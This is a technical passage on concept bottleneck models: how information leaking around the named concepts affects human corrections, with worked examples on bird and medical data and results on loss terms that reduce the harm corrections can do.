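Here $z_j$ is the logit of the corrected concept and $z_{\setminus j}$ denotes all the other logits. A CBM learns to predict the concept from the logit, but it doesn't provide $p(z_j \mid c_j)$, the distribution of the logit given the concept. Inverting the sigmoid doesn't provide it either, because by Bayes' rule $p(z_j \mid c_j)$ also depends on how common each logit value is in the data.

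Leakage makes the problem worse. Suppose the red-wing logits cluster around 4 for species A, 2 for B, −2 for C and −4 for D. The 95th percentile then lies in A's cluster, so a birdwatcher who confirms that a B has a red wing in effect tells the model that the bird is an A. Entering 2 would cause the opposite error, because no single number represents only "red wing". Averaging over both clusters, as the formula requires, would remove the bias towards A by giving A and B equal chances. Wing colour alone can't justify more than that, but the correction would still erase the information that had identified the bird.

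Training a minimal CBM pushes the logits of all red-winged birds towards 3, so a person can enter 3 to mark a bird's wings as red. Almudévar and colleagues compared models on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, correcting either the least certain concepts first or random ones. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially while some concepts were still uncorrected. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of how corrected values were chosen, because the ordinary CBMs used percentiles. But on AwA2, where every model leaked little, the ordinary CBMs responded almost as well as the others even though they still used percentiles. This suggests that using percentiles is harmful mainly when the logits also contain other information.

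### Which leaky models respond to corrections

An intervention curve shows how task accuracy changes as a program corrects more concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga plotted these curves for the version of CUB with 22 concepts, correcting a whole attribute group at a time. The independent CBM was the reference with minimal leakage. ProbCBM, like the CEM, represents each concept with a vector.

| Model | 22 concepts | 22 concepts, trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ | All 112 concepts |
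|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, ProbCBM, hybrid CBM with few unnamed activations | improve | – | improve |
| Joint logit CBM, hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed activations | don't improve | improve | improve |
| CEM without RandInt | doesn't improve | improves | improves slightly |

The models in the first row improved about as much as the reference or more, so leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections. The CEM results show that training with corrections makes the difference. The CEM has the same vectors and the same capacity for leakage with or without RandInt, which corrects random concepts during training, but only the version trained with RandInt improved on the incomplete set.

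The loss term $L_{\text{int}}$, the task loss when every concept is set to its true value, similarly trains the other models on corrected concepts. For the logit CBM, Espinosa Zarlenga entered 5 for "yes" and −5 for "no" instead of percentiles. These numbers are just as arbitrary, but a label predictor trained on them throughout can learn what they mean. He chose the weight of $L_{\text{int}}$ by the area under the intervention curve on validation images, so he selected the repaired models partly for the property he was testing.

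After several corrections, the large hybrid CBM was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. The leaked information was therefore still useful after those corrections.

Even the network trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ but without a concept loss had a rising curve, although its 22 editable neurons predicted the concepts much less accurately than the hybrid model's did. A model can thus learn to use corrections without learning to predict the concepts accurately.

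Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ can't preserve extra information that a model can store only in its concept values. On AwA2 with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint soft CBMs trained with this loss began with higher accuracy than independent CBMs, then lost accuracy as the program corrected their concept values. These models have one number per concept, so correcting all nine leaves only the nine true values.

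A side channel can also be too powerful. Another test used SUN Attributes, which has 717 scene categories with only about 20 photographs each. An unnamed activation can memorise the label of every training image, which brings $L_{\text{int}}$ close to 0 without using the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore switched off a random 75% of the unnamed activations at each training step.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

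Corrections may matter most when an image differs from the training data, such as an x-ray that is too noisy for the model but clear enough for a radiologist. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this case in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) and found that leaky models that respond well to corrections on familiar images can fail on these. After a program had corrected every concept, a CEM was significantly less accurate on noisy CUB photographs than on clean ones, while an ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both.

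The difference comes from what a correction replaces. In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept fills the whole bottleneck with fixed values, so the noise no longer matters. In a CEM, a correction only selects one of two vectors, and the encoder has computed both from the noisy image. Suppose the "present" vector for a red-winged bird with a pointed beak is usually (3, 1), where the second entry indicates the beak. If noise changes the vector to (3, −6), the birdwatcher can select it but can't repair its second entry. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their plots, the bottleneck values of noisy and clean photographs formed separate groups, even after the program had corrected every concept.

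One proposed minimum standard, bounded intervenability, is that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the corrected values. In the park with four equally common species, if the birdwatcher tells the model whether the wing is red, the model should identify at least half the birds, however bad the photographs are. This standard conflicts with using leaked information to compensate for missing concepts, because leaked information that remains after a correction can still be wrong.

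Their model, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept a fixed "present" vector $\bar{c}_i^{+}$, which is the same for every image, and adds a residual $r_i^{+}(x)$ computed from the image:

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x)$$

The "absent" vector has the same form. $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits, so an uncertain prediction shrinks the residual. If the fixed vector is (3, 0) and the residual for a clear photograph is (0, 1), a red-wing probability of 0.95 gives (3, 0.71). For a noisy photograph with the residual (0, −6) and a probability of 0.6, the result is (3, −0.17), so most of the harmful residual is gone.

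This worked because noise made the concept predictions less certain. MixCEM outperformed the other models on familiar and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections. But networks can be confident about images unlike any they have seen. If the probability for the noisy photograph had been 0.95, the second entry would have been −4.3. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calibrate the probabilities after training, but this helps only if the calibration also holds for the new images.

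### Harm at the end and harm along the way

Most people will correct a few concepts and leave the rest, especially if a model has hundreds. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, showed that this can be harmful even if correcting everything is safe. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the average task loss when every concept in $S$ has its true value and the side channel is unchanged, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss without corrections. A positive value means harm. Endpoint harm is the value for the full set, and partial harm is the value for a smaller one.

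Partial harm doesn't require leakage. Suppose the encoder for the park warden, who needs to know only whether a bird's wing and beak agree, is right about both concepts in nine photographs out of ten and wrong about both in the tenth, regardless of species. The two mistakes cancel out, so every label is right. Correcting only the wing makes one label in ten wrong, which is partial harm. Correcting the beak as well makes every label right again, so endpoint harm is 0.

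### A correction worse than the mistake

Verghese and colleagues also proved that sufficiency and localisation, the two conditions for benign leakage, don't guarantee that corrections help. They did so by constructing a model in which a correction causes a larger error than the one it fixes. As a medical illustration, suppose a bone spur adds 1 point to a patient's severity score and worn cartilage adds $b$ points, say 10. Each condition occurs in half of patients, independently of the other. Only the bone spur is a named concept, and the encoder misreads it with a small probability $p$.

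The side channel consists of one unnamed activation, $Z$. It doesn't record the cartilage directly. It is 1 if the state of the cartilage differs from the predicted bone spur, and 0 if the two match. With $C$ for the true bone spur, $\hat{C}$ for the predicted one, $U$ for worn cartilage and $\oplus$ for XOR,

$$Y = C + bU, \qquad Z = \hat{C} \oplus U, \qquad f(\hat{C}, Z) = \hat{C} + b\,(\hat{C} \oplus Z)$$

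The label predictor $f$ computes the cartilage condition from the predicted bone spur and the unnamed activation. Suppose the encoder misses the bone spur in a patient who has both conditions and a true score of 11.

1. The bone-spur concept is 0. The cartilage is worn, which differs from this prediction, so the unnamed activation is 1.
2. The label predictor correctly infers worn cartilage and returns 10, which is 1 point too low.
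3. A radiologist enters 1 for the bone spur. The unnamed activation stays at 1.
4. The label predictor now computes that the cartilage differs from a bone spur that is present, so it must be healthy. It returns 1, which is 10 points too low.

The same thing happens whenever the encoder misreads the bone spur. In this fraction $p$ of cases, the squared error rises from 1 to $b^2$, so the average squared error rises by $(b^2 - 1)\,p$. With $b = 10$ and $p = 0.01$, the average rises from 0.01 to 1.

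Sufficiency almost holds in this model. The predicted bone spur is nearly always right, so anyone who knows the true one can nearly always work out the cartilage from $Z$. The shortfall equals the entropy of the encoder's mistakes, which is 0.08 bits for $p = 0.01$. Localisation holds exactly, because the true bone spur provides 1 bit about the score and the learned concept also provides 1 bit to someone who knows $Z$. The condition compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. Given $Z$, the learned concept reveals the state of the cartilage, while the true concept reveals only the bone spur.

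A small enough $p$ brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, and a large enough $b$ then makes the harm arbitrarily large. But the harm can grow without limit only if the score's range is unlimited. If the score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the harm is $p\,(b-1)/(b+1)$, which is always less than $p$. The share of patients with a wrong score is $p$ both before and after the correction. The theorem disproves the guarantee, but it doesn't show that corrections could ruin a bird classifier with few concept errors.

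Perfect sufficiency wouldn't help either. We can extend the example with a second unnamed activation that is 1 whenever the encoder has misread the bone spur. The label predictor can then reverse the mistake, so every score is right before any correction, and both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly. But when the radiologist corrects a misread bone spur, the label predictor still reverses the entry, and the score of the patient with both medical conditions falls from 11 to 0. The extension is artificial, since an encoder that could detect its own mistakes could also avoid them, but it meets the definition.

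$L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise both models because it measures the loss after all concepts are set to their true values. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the two conditions than to the training method based on them. But $L_{\text{int}}$ does not directly constrain what happens when only some concepts are correct.

### Penalising each harmful step

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

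$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}_{(S,i)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\Big]_+$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and concept $i$ is the next to be corrected. The plus sign sets negative differences to 0. For each training batch, the method samples five such steps, from the first correction to the last. If one correction lowers the loss on one photograph by 0.3 and raises it on another by 0.1, the average falls, so the correction is not harmful by the earlier definition, but $L_{\text{mono}}$ still penalises the increase on the second photograph.

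The monotonic loss trains the label predictor and the side channel but can't change the concept predictions directly. Otherwise, training could make corrections look more helpful by making the concept predictions worse.

Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 hybrid models on artificial data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones. Five named concepts were few enough to test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. $L_{\text{int}}$ removed the average endpoint harm but left partial harm, and adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. $L_{\text{mono}}$ alone reduced endpoint harm less than $L_{\text{int}}$ did. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders were higher when the hidden concepts mattered more to the task, but the largest partial harm was unrelated to their importance.

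For the test on CUB, they drew 80 sets of 50 attributes and trained three hybrid models on each. They sampled 512 random orders of correction, since 50 concepts allow about $10^{15}$ different sets. $L_{\text{int}}$ lowered average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything became slightly helpful. But most orders still passed through a harmful state:

| | $L_{\text{int}}$ | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
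|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm, average over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with at least one harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Task accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

Without either loss, task accuracy was 77.94% and the concept error was 0.1410. $L_{\text{int}}$ therefore made the displayed concepts about a tenth less accurate, and $L_{\text{mono}}$ reversed about two thirds of that decline.

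The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than $10^{-8}$, and each order had 49 intermediate states in which this could happen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 would lower a typical probability of 0.700 to about 0.696, a change few users would notice.

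The benefits were just as small. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts would raise the same probability from 0.700 to about 0.701. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model gained far more from corrections on CUB, but it was trained with five times as much weight on $L_{\text{int}}$ and with class-level concept labels. With those labels, a program that corrects the colour of a hidden belly gives the model the species' usual colour. Verghese and colleagues used the noisier labels of the individual photographs. Nobody has tested how much of the difference is due to the labels, but large gains from corrections on the usual version of CUB probably overstate what a person looking at a single photograph could achieve.

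People also wouldn't make corrections in random order. A birdwatcher who marks a wing as red would also remove "brown wing", whereas a program that corrects single attributes in random order can leave both in place for many steps. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of the partial harm may come from such implausible combinations. But averages over the test set can hide harm to individuals. A correction that helps most patients a little can still have a negative $\eta$ even if it doesn't help a few others or makes them much worse off.

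### Reading leakage off a correction curve

A model can leak a lot of information and still have a rising curve, as the CEM and the large hybrid CBM do. The end of the curve is more informative than its slope, and should be compared with the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts, which Parisini and colleagues use as the reference for $S_{\text{int}}$.

| Accuracy after correcting everything | Likely explanation |
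|---|---|
| above the reference | leaked information survives the corrections and improves predictions |
| equal to the reference | there was no leakage, the corrections erased it, or the surviving information has no net effect |
| below the reference | the label predictor relied on details that the corrections removed, or the entered values and the side channel don't fit together |

A model with a good curve can still leak, as the middle row shows. A joint soft CBM trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ may leak heavily before correction and still reach the reference accuracy afterward, because full correction removes everything except the true concepts. Comparing the model's accuracy before any corrections with the reference is a better test for leakage.

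The slope mostly reflects how much room the model has to improve, which is greater when its encoder mispredicts many concepts. The independent CBM on CUB with 22 concepts starts at only 48% accuracy, so its curve can rise steeply even though it leaks little. A model that starts at 73% with the help of leaked information may have a flatter curve and still be more accurate at every point.
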